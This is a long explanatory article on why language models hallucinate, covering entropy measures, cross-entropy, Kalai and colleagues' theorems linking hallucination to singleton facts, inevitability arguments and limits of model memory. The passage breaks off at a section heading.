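# Why AI Models Hallucinate, and Whether Entropy Explains It

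## What hallucination and entropy mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models, and they sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as facts, which is commonly called hallucination. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, genetics software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) presented in *Building pangenome graphs*. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not spell PGGB. DeepSeek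 answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the three abstained, which here means declining to guess, for instance by answering "I don't know".

One informal explanation of hallucination is that it is a "pressure against entropy". Entropy measures uncertainty, and the idea is that something drives a model to remove uncertainty, so it invents answers. Whether this explains anything depends on what "hallucination", "entropy" and "pressure" mean, and at least two of those words have several meanings in the research literature.

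### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the term expanded to include factual errors.

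The history left a useful distinction between errors about a supplied text and errors about the world. The first kind conflicts with a document the model was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article in which a company called TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. A summary in which TechCorp beats expectations is wrong, and anyone can confirm this by reading the article. With an error about the world, there is no supplied document to check. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is wrong because Jon Fosse won it. The model could draw only on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The PGGB answers are also errors about the world.

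A model's reply can be true of the world but contradict the text in its prompt. For example, the prompt might state that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model might reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Because of such cases, Liu and colleagues define hallucination relative to a stated reference (a document, a database, the real world), together with a rule for which source takes priority when sources conflict.

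*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, counting an output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data. It treats factual accuracy as a separate matter. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer was out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so it is a hallucination only under the broader definition. This matters for any account of hallucination based on uncertainty, because a model can give an outdated answer without being uncertain at all.

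### From scores to words

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step the network processes the text so far and computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

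Here zᵢ is the score of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, which the operator can choose freely to flatten or sharpen the probabilities.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service assistant with only four possible tokens, which stand for looking up an order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to about 19.13. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

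To pick a token, the software lays these probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1 and generates a pseudo-random number. A value of 0.50 falls in the first stretch, so the assistant looks up the order. A value of 0.70 falls between 0.637 and 0.839, so it escalates the case. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Operators can also set the software to always take the top-scoring token, which removes chance from the procedure. The softmax formula contains no measure of truth, and because the exponential of any number is positive, it gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, including tokens that would begin a false sentence.

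### Shannon entropy

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has two outcomes, each with probability ½ and each contributing ½ × 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. If nothing is known about a person's birthday, the 365 dates (leaving out 29 February) are equally likely and the entropy is log₂ 365, or 8.51 bits. Finding the date would take between eight and nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions on average. Many papers use natural logarithms instead and give entropy in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

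For the customer-service assistant, the entropy depends heavily on the temperature:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.78 |

The network's scores are the same in every row. An operator can more than double the entropy by adjusting a setting, without changing anything the model has learned.

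### Four quantities that share a name

The figures in the table are token entropies. Each measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are at one position in the text. Token entropy is a poor measure of what the model doesn't know. It can be high when the model has many equally good ways to phrase a fact. It can also be low when the model is wrong, because the probabilities may peak sharply on a false answer, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) points out.

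Semantic entropy deals with the phrasing problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch arbitrary wrong answers. They put the same question to a model several times, group the answers by meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. If four answers out of five say that a bank's profit rose and one says the opposite, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. If all five agree, it is zero, however differently they are worded. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a chatbot that gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for one researcher's birthday. Three equally frequent meanings give a semantic entropy of 1.58 bits, but the token entropy within any one of those replies may still have been low at almost every position.

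Cross-entropy is a measure used in training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the real next token more probable. The text has no labels marking which statements are true. The algorithm reduces the cross-entropy, which is the model's average surprise at the real next token. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a token given a probability of ½ has a surprise of 1 bit, and one given 1/365 has a surprise of 8.51 bits.

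Arguments about hallucination often slide from "training reduces cross-entropy" to "training reduces entropy". The two are related by an identity:

cross-entropy = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and is zero only when the two are equal. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so it can reduce only the divergence. Suppose a model has to predict the birthdays of people who never appear in the training text, and those birthdays are spread evenly over the year. A model that gives every date the same probability has an entropy and a cross-entropy of 8.51 bits each and a divergence of zero, and no model can do better. A model that puts half its probability on 1 January and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364 days is more certain, with an entropy of 5.25 bits, but its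 cross-entropy is worse, at 9.48 bits.

The evenly spread model is also perfectly calibrated. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they are true. Similarly, it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. To measure miscalibration, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A group with 92 per cent confidence and 75 per cent accuracy has a gap of 17 points. A calibrated model can still give mostly false answers. If a model correctly gives each date a probability of 1/365, and the software prints a date drawn from those probabilities, the date will be wrong 364 times in 365.

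Post-training covers the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They include fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. There is evidence that these stages do lower entropy. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that tuning models to follow instructions lowers their entropy but raises their cross-entropy, and that the largest models end up with too little entropy. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that such training makes a model's outputs less varied.

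Shannon took the name "entropy" from physics because his formula has the same form as one that Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs worked out in the 1870s. In the physical formula, the probabilities are those of the microscopic arrangements of matter in a system, and a constant in front gives the result in joules per kelvin. Softmax also has the same form as the Gibbs distribution for a body at a fixed temperature. Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, stresses that the likeness is formal, because the T in softmax is a number in a program and has no connection with the processor's temperature.

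The formal likeness also poses a difficulty for the entropy claim. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) restates a standard result: for fixed scores, softmax is the only distribution that maximises the average score plus T times the entropy. If the formula is read as a balance of pressures, entropy gains influence as T rises. Without the entropy term, all the probability would go to the top-scoring token.

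### Five readings of the claim

The general claim is that models produce falsehoods because something drives them to reduce uncertainty. "Pressure against entropy" is not the name of an established theory. Phan (2026) gives the fullest published version of this claim in *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models*. Kalai and colleagues write of "statistical pressure towards hallucination", but they are referring to a different idea, their proof that pretraining produces errors on facts that follow no pattern.

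The general form of the claim doesn't specify the cause or which entropy decreases. It has at least five possible versions, and one may be true even if another is false.

- Training pushes uncertainty down. Pretraining lowers cross-entropy for months on end, and on this reading it leaves the model with sharp predictions even where it has learned nothing. The birthday arithmetic already counts against the simplest version, since unwarranted sharpness raises the loss.
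- Limited memory squeezes facts. A million unrelated birthdays carry 8.51 million bits, and a network has a finite number of parameters in which to hold them along with everything else. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much error is unavoidable when information is stored in too few bits, applies here. The entropy in question is that of the facts themselves.
- Choosing words forces commitment. Before the draw there may be 365 live possibilities; afterwards there is one date on the page, with no mark to show whether its probability was 0.9 or 0.003. Later tokens then build on it.
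- Post-training punishes uncertainty. If graders prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", reinforcement learning will make confident answers more common, whether or not the model has grounds for them. "Pressure" is close to literal here, because there is a reward and the model's behaviour shifts towards it.
- Physical law is at work. On this reading the second law of thermodynamics, or the energy cost of computation, bears on what a model asserts. It needs the physicist's entropy, and it needs a link between the state of the hardware and the truth of the output.

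### Three tests of an explanation

Hallucination is easy to describe in terms of entropy, because a model produces every token from a probability distribution and every distribution has an entropy. That description alone does not explain why models hallucinate.

A language model generates true and false sentences through the same softmax and the same random draw, so that process alone cannot explain why some are false. In Gamal Eldin's measurements, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 95.0 to 81.9 to 61.8 per cent on easy, medium and hard sets of a thousand mathematics problems each, while its average token entropy barely changed (0.172, 0.167 and 0.186 nats). These averages can hide a difference in entropy between individual right and wrong answers, so token entropy may still be a useful signal. But the result counts against the idea that a model's overall level of entropy determines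 its error rate.

Abstentions also need to be considered separately, because a model that always replies "I don't know" has zero entropy across its answers and never invents anything. Phan similarly observes that honest refusals have low token entropy and low semantic entropy. A drive to reduce uncertainty therefore leads to "I don't know" as readily as to a made-up birthday, so an explanation based on entropy needs another reason why the model produces the birthday.

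An entropy account of hallucination adds knowledge only if it predicts a pattern that other accounts miss and experiments then find that pattern. Kalai and colleagues offer a fairly strong competing account, which ties a pretrained model's error rate to a quantity researchers can count, the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. Converting the same figure into bits only adds vocabulary. An entropy account would have to predict something the counting argument does not, such as how token entropy changes just before a fabricated name.

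Raising the temperature, the obvious remedy if too little entropy caused hallucination, helps in neither example. In the customer-service example, raising it from 1 to 2 increases the probability of the least suitable action from 0.019 to 0.079. For an unknown birthday, the temperature makes no difference, because softmax turns 365 equal scores into 365 equal probabilities at every setting, and the software still prints one date.

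## Why training on true text still produces false statements

Models repeat some of the errors in their training text, but pretraining leads to false statements even if every training sentence is true. Kalai and colleagues proved this in a paper released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. The proof applies to any model that closely fits the source of its training text after seeing a finite sample, whatever its architecture and whether or not it writes one token at a time.

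The proof needs a condition like this because models that never hallucinate are easy to build. OpenAI's preprint mentions a model that always answers "I don't know" and another that recites random documents from an error-free training set. Both predict text badly because they give zero probability to almost every true sentence that someone might write next. A model with exactly the right probabilities would also avoid errors, but learning them would take an impractical amount of text.

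### From probabilities to a yes-or-no question

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts, leaving out gibberish, and divide it into valid texts and errors. Abstentions count as valid. All the training text is valid. A model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing text with deciding whether a finished text is valid. Half of the test items for the second task come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A classifier that rejects everything is therefore right half the time.

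Any language model can serve as such a classifier without further training. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the model's probability for the whole text. The classifier accepts the text as valid if this probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and rejects it otherwise. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model produced only errors, all equally often.

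Theorem 1 links the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration. For all the texts above the threshold combined, δ is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training source.

One example is a set of 365 statements about the birthday of a person whom the training text never mentions. One statement is true and 364 are false, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, so its misclassification rate is ½. The theorem's lower bound on the model's error rate is twice the misclassification rate, minus |V|/|E| and δ. Here |V|/|E| is 1/364, and δ is zero because no statement has a probability above the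 threshold, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

The factor of 2 and the two corrections come from the two kinds of mistake a classifier can make. One is accepting a false text. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting it adds that much to the misclassification rate. The classifier accepts a text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the same text adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate.

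The classifier may also reject true texts. Suppose the rejected true texts make up 20 per cent of the training source. The model then puts 20 per cent of its own output, give or take δ, at or below the threshold. True texts can account for little of that output. There are only |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output. The rest of the output at or below the threshold must be false.

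|V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. For a true-or-false question it equals 1, which makes the bound useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice. Theorem 2 extends the result to prompts by averaging the error rate over the questions people ask.

A model that always abstains satisfies Theorem 1 because its δ is large. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, gives an example in which "I don't know" makes up 10 per cent of the training source. The classifier accepts only that sentence and rejects the other 90 per cent of valid text. Valid text is half the test, so the classifier gets 45 per cent of the test wrong, which the theorem doubles to 90 per cent. But δ is also 90 per cent, because the sentence makes up all of the model's output and only 10 per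 cent of the source. Subtracting δ leaves nothing of the bound.

### Why pretraining keeps models calibrated

Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising cross-entropy makes δ small in pretrained models. Theorem 1 would be of little interest otherwise. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 60 per cent of a model's output but only 40 per cent of the training source. Multiplying the probabilities of all those texts by the same number below 1, then rescaling the whole distribution to sum to 1, can reduce their share to 40 per cent. This lowers the cross-entropy by 0.12 bits per text without teaching the model any facts. In general, the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier has size δ. If training has reached a minimum and the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment, δ must be zero.

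The model in this example gave too much probability to the texts it rated most likely, and training made it less certain. The entropy claim requires pretraining to have the opposite effect. There is some evidence that real models behave like the one in the example. On a multiple-choice exam, the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4 closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. The exam offered only a few options per question, so it is indirect evidence about calibration over freely written statements.

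### Counting the facts that appear once

Theorem 1 reduces hallucination to misclassification but doesn't explain why a good model would misclassify anything. When facts follow no pattern, it does so because the training text doesn't contain all of them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already found a way to estimate how much is missing. They used the Good–Turing method, which originated with Alan Turing and which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be new as the share of past observations that occurred exactly once.

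Suppose a training text contains ten statements of birthdays: four of Albert Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and three from the obituaries of different people whom the text mentions nowhere else. The three obituary statements are singletons, so the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 30 per cent chance of concerning someone new. This is because, if any one of the ten statements were removed, the other nine would still mention the same person unless the removed statement came from an obituary, which is true of three in ten. The estimate is 30 per cent, even though three of the five people appear only once, because it is a share of statements and not of people.

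Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate roughly equal to, or higher than, the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Their example is a post saying that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. If half of all such posts appear exactly once in the training text, about half of those a calibrated model writes will be invented. A larger training set may not help, because in many datasets the fraction of items that appear once stays constant as the dataset grows.

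Their analysis left out prompts and abstentions. Theorem 3 includes both:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest. The bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability. If 20 per cent of a billion birthday examples are singletons, the two middle terms subtract 0.55 and 0.50 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18.9 per cent of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the term in N alone subtracts 90 points, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

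The unavoidable errors concern facts that never appear in the training text, not the singletons, which only help to estimate how many such facts there are. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training text, including all the singletons. For a missing fact, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. In the birthday example its error rate is at most 20.0 per cent, so the lower bound is nearly as high as it could be. Errors on facts that a model did see come from limited memory instead.

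The same construction explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. If the training text has 100 places where someone could state an obscure birthday, and the writers say "I don't know" in 20 of them and give a date in the other 80, a calibrated model will also give a date 80 times in 100. The writers who gave dates had looked them up or remembered them, but the model has no basis for choosing a date.

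To prove the lower bound, Kalai and colleagues use the fact that training gives a model no information about the missing answers. The proof can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. Because the classifier was fixed before the draw, its expected misclassification rate on the missing facts is ½. By Theorem 1, the model's error rate on those facts is at least about twice that, so it is almost certain to get them wrong.

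### Facts with a pattern and facts without one

Theorem 3 covers only arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication date of *The Shining*, 1977. A model has to learn that date from text that mentions it, whereas it can learn a rule that gives the right answer to a sum it has never seen. Country capitals are also arbitrary, but they appear so often that their singleton rate is about zero, so the bound is uninformative. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

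This account explains invented references to books and articles less well. Authors and publishers want attention, so most titles appear in many places and few should be singletons. Yet false references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their theorem does not explain these errors and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

Models make some errors even when the training text contains all the information they need. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a poor model. Theorem 1 applies to it, because such a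 model also misclassifies, but singletons do not cause it.

The assumptions are strict even for arbitrary facts. Theorem 3 requires that each correct answer be equally likely to be any of the candidates and independent of all the others. Birthdays come close to meeting this requirement, but hometowns don't, because a surname can make some countries much more likely than others, and a model that has learned this will beat a random guess. Kalai and Vempala allow for some unevenness, but their guarantee weakens as the unevenness grows. The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that training examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source. Real training data meets neither condition. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when facts have several wordings or when the training text contains errors, so they regard these simplifications as making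 hallucination less likely.

### Does lower cross-entropy mean lower entropy?

The identity that links cross-entropy to entropy is a test of the claim that pretraining drives a model's uncertainty down. To derive it, write p(x) for how often a text x occurs in the source and q(x) for the model's probability. The cross-entropy is −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x). Subtracting log₂ p(x) inside the sum and adding it back gives

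−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The two terms on the right are the entropy of the text and the KL divergence from the data to the model. Training changes only q, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the source exactly, which makes the model's entropy equal to that of the text. A model with lower entropy than the text has a higher loss than this minimum.

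The divergence is also asymmetric. Its terms are weighted by p, so the loss grows quickly when a model gives a low probability to something that occurs, and becomes infinite if that probability is zero. Minimising cross-entropy therefore discourages a model from ruling out possibilities.

Real training uses a finite sample of text, which may state someone's birthday just once. Only one date then follows that name, and a network can lower its loss by putting nearly all its probability on that date. That certainty is justified for that person, but the network might also be certain about the birthdays of people who are absent from the text, even though the loss doesn't reward it. The identity can't rule this out, because it describes the ideal result of training, not how a particular network responds to a name that wasn't in its training text.

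But even if networks do carry it over, the extra certainty doesn't add errors. Here are four possible models, each answering a question about the birthday of someone who is absent from the training text:

| Model's answer | Entropy (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) | Chance of a false date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any date, all equally likely | 8.51 | 8.51 | 364/365 |
| 1 January half the time, otherwise any other date | 5.25 | 9.48 | 364/365 |
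| Always 1 January | 0 | infinite | 364/365 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | infinite | 0 |

The cross-entropies are for a source that always gives a date, with every date equally likely. If a model names date d with probability q(d), its chance of naming the right date is the sum of q(d) × 1/365 over all dates. For a model that always names a date, the probabilities add up to 1, so the chance is 1/365 however they are spread, and it doesn't depend on the model's entropy. The last two models have the same entropy and the same cross-entropy, but one is almost always wrong and the other is never wrong.

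The false date comes from missing information combined with a failure to abstain.

### Experiments with overconfident models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the Kalai–Vempala bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which Kalai and Vempala reviewed. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 statements listing a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. As they raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent. That slope is half what the bound would give for calibrated models. The models also became less calibrated as singletons increased, and the bound allows less calibrated models to hallucinate less.

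Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating some of the training examples. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a language model, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28 per cent. Towards the end of training, they repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times each. The hallucination rate in freely written biographies fell by about 40 per cent. When they asked the model for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

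The repetition moved probability towards statements that the model had learned well, and hallucination went down. Miao and Kearns did not report the model's entropy, but a shift of this kind would normally lower it. If a push towards certainty made models hallucinate, hallucination should have gone up. A model can stick to people it has learned about when it writes freely, but not when a user asks for the birthday of someone it hasn't learned about.

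However, this result may not generalise. In two versions of GPT-2, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucination, but repeating them at the start reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. All the models in the study were small and several years old.

### Giving up calibration

The guarantee in Theorem 1 disappears when a model is badly calibrated. If a model gives 1 January as everyone's birthday, its δ is 364/365 and the bound falls to about zero, although its error rate is still 364/365. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a result that holds whether or not a model is calibrated. They define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. If only a few of the unseen statements are true, and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, then almost all innovation is hallucination.

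Suppose there are a billion unseen statements and at most a million of them are true. There is at least a 95 per cent chance that at least 98 per cent of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. Because false statements are so much more numerous, a model that spreads its probability over the unseen statements puts nearly all of it on false ones, and a model that concentrates on one statement has almost certainly picked a false one. More training text doesn't change this as long as the model still gives probability to unseen statements.

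Das and Srivastava get this generality by assuming that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is a strong assumption because it excludes any kind of inference. A model that correctly adds two numbers it has never seen together is innovating without hallucinating, so the theorem applies only to arbitrary facts. Their experiment adds little support because it tests for nonsense more than for factual error. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked people and language models whether each generated text could be a review.

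Some researchers treat hallucination as a failure of calibration, including Hu, Zhang and colleagues in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026). Their view is compatible with the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate, because the two use different senses of calibration. Hu and colleagues' "semantic" miscalibration means that a model's confidence does not reflect whether its answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole statements with their frequencies in the training source. A pretrained model may give 3 July its proper probability of 1/365 and still print "3 July" with no sign of doubt.

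### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the best-known argument. It imagines numbered lists of all the models of some kind and all possible questions, and defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question instead has to differ from the answers of all the models up to that number, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

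The argument is valid, but its definition of hallucination is very broad. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output per question and count any other output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" generally counts as one. They also choose the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, and nothing implies that the questions people ask are like that. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that together make up only a tiny share of actual use. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states this middle position in its title.

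OpenAI's preprint counters the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a simple program that would never hallucinate. The program would combine a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would correctly answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8". According to the preprint, hallucination is therefore inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and Vempala had likewise warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

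The reply works only if abstaining is acceptable. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts silence or refusal as failing the task. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls hallucination inevitable for any system that learns over open-ended domains. Both use the same kind of construction as Xu and colleagues. But if a hallucination is a plausible falsehood presented as fact, abstaining isn't hallucinating, and the inevitability claim fails.

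A model that abstains to avoid errors may also have to abstain on questions that have answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows this for mathematics. In a formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. Imamura applies a classical theorem to show that no program can always reply, answer "yes" to every provable statement and answer "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program that always replies "yes", "no" or "abstain" and never errs must therefore abstain on some provable or disprovable statements. In simpler theories, such as arithmetic with only addition, a program can decide every statement, so this limit doesn't apply. Imamura describes the finding as a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

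A model loses little by declining to answer when asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training data, since a guess would have only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give a point for a correct guess and nothing for "I don't know".

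## How limited memory distorts facts the model has seen

A model can also give the wrong birthday for someone whose birthday appeared in its training text. The singleton result doesn't cover this error, because it concerns facts that the text leaves out. One explanation is that the model has too little memory to store everything it saw. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which take up about 32 gigabytes, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. The text is more than 200 times the size of the model, so the model can't keep a full copy.

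### Why patternless facts compress badly

Compression works by replacing many facts with a short rule. If a fact follows from no rule, the model has to store it separately, and the number of bits this takes depends on how many values the fact could have had.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with biographies of invented people, whose details a program picked at random. The birth date is one of 67,200 possible dates, so it carries 16.04 bits. The birth city carries 7.64, the university 8.23, the degree subject 6.64, the employer 8.04 and the pronoun 1, for a total of about 47.6 bits. The biographies also name the city where each person works, but this adds almost nothing because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters, which a model needs to learn only once per employer. Because the other details are random, no compression method can store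 a million of these biographies in fewer than 47.6 million bits on average.

After training models of many sizes on such biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter if it sees each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit if it sees each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or about 294 million biographies. Morris and colleagues used random tokens, which contain nothing to learn except the sequences themselves, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter in a test with random labels. How much a parameter can store therefore depends heavily on the material and the training.

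Even a model with room for 294 million biographies can run out of memory, because real training text contains much else that also takes up room. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though the model saw each useful fact 100 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

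In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) looked for the same limit in published models by asking them about obscure facts, such as the year an institution was founded. If the year could be any of about 500, it carries about 9 bits of information. Across 93 models of known size, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size, although their reasoning has improved quickly. These results fit a storage limit, but larger models usually also train on more text, so size may not be the only cause.

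### Telling facts from plausible falsehoods

Rate-distortion theory gives the smallest error that any storage scheme can achieve with a given number of bits. Guo and Li (2026) applied it to factual memory in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treating factual judgement as membership testing. In their setup, a few claims from a huge set of plausible ones are randomly chosen to be facts. The model sees every fact during training, and all other claims count as false. It is then given a claim and scores how likely it is to be a fact, from 0 to 1.

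In this set-up, the training data includes every fact and the model is free to reject any claim, so any errors it makes must have a different cause from the one Kalai and colleagues studied.

The Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom published in 1970, is a simple and widely used membership tester. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which converts it into a position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To check an item, the software computes its positions the same way and accepts it if all those bits are 1. The filter accepts every item that was added, but also some that were never added, because other items happened to set the same bits.

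A counting argument gives the minimum memory a filter needs for a given rate of false acceptances. Suppose a filter accepts 1 per cent of all plausible claims. The chance that a random fact falls within that 1 per cent is 1/100, and the chance that n random facts all do is (1/100)ⁿ. To cover every possible set of n facts, the filter needs about 100ⁿ memory states. Distinguishing that many states takes n × log₂ 100 bits, or 6.64 bits per fact. Each halving of the rate of false acceptances requires one more bit per fact.

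With a 1 per cent error rate, the filter needs 6.64 bits per fact, or about 830 kilobytes for a million facts. If there are also a billion plausible falsehoods, it accepts ten million of them, or ten for every fact, so about 91 per cent of the claims it accepts are false. An exact list of the facts would take about 11.4 bits per fact, and that figure rises by one bit each time the number of plausible falsehoods doubles. With a quadrillion falsehoods, the list would take 31 bits per fact, while the filter would still need 6.64 bits per fact for the same error rate.

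Guo and Li's theorem extends this result to graded scores. Let P be the distribution of the scores that a model gives to facts, and Q the distribution of the scores it gives to falsehoods. When facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims,

bits needed per fact = the smallest possible value of Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum is the KL divergence of P from Q, and the minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within a chosen limit. For the filter, P gives "accept" probability 1 and Q gives it 0.01, so the sum has one term, log₂(1/0.01), which is again 6.64. Guo and Li prove that no scheme can use less memory than this minimum and that some schemes come arbitrarily close to it.

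### Why the best use of memory produces confident errors

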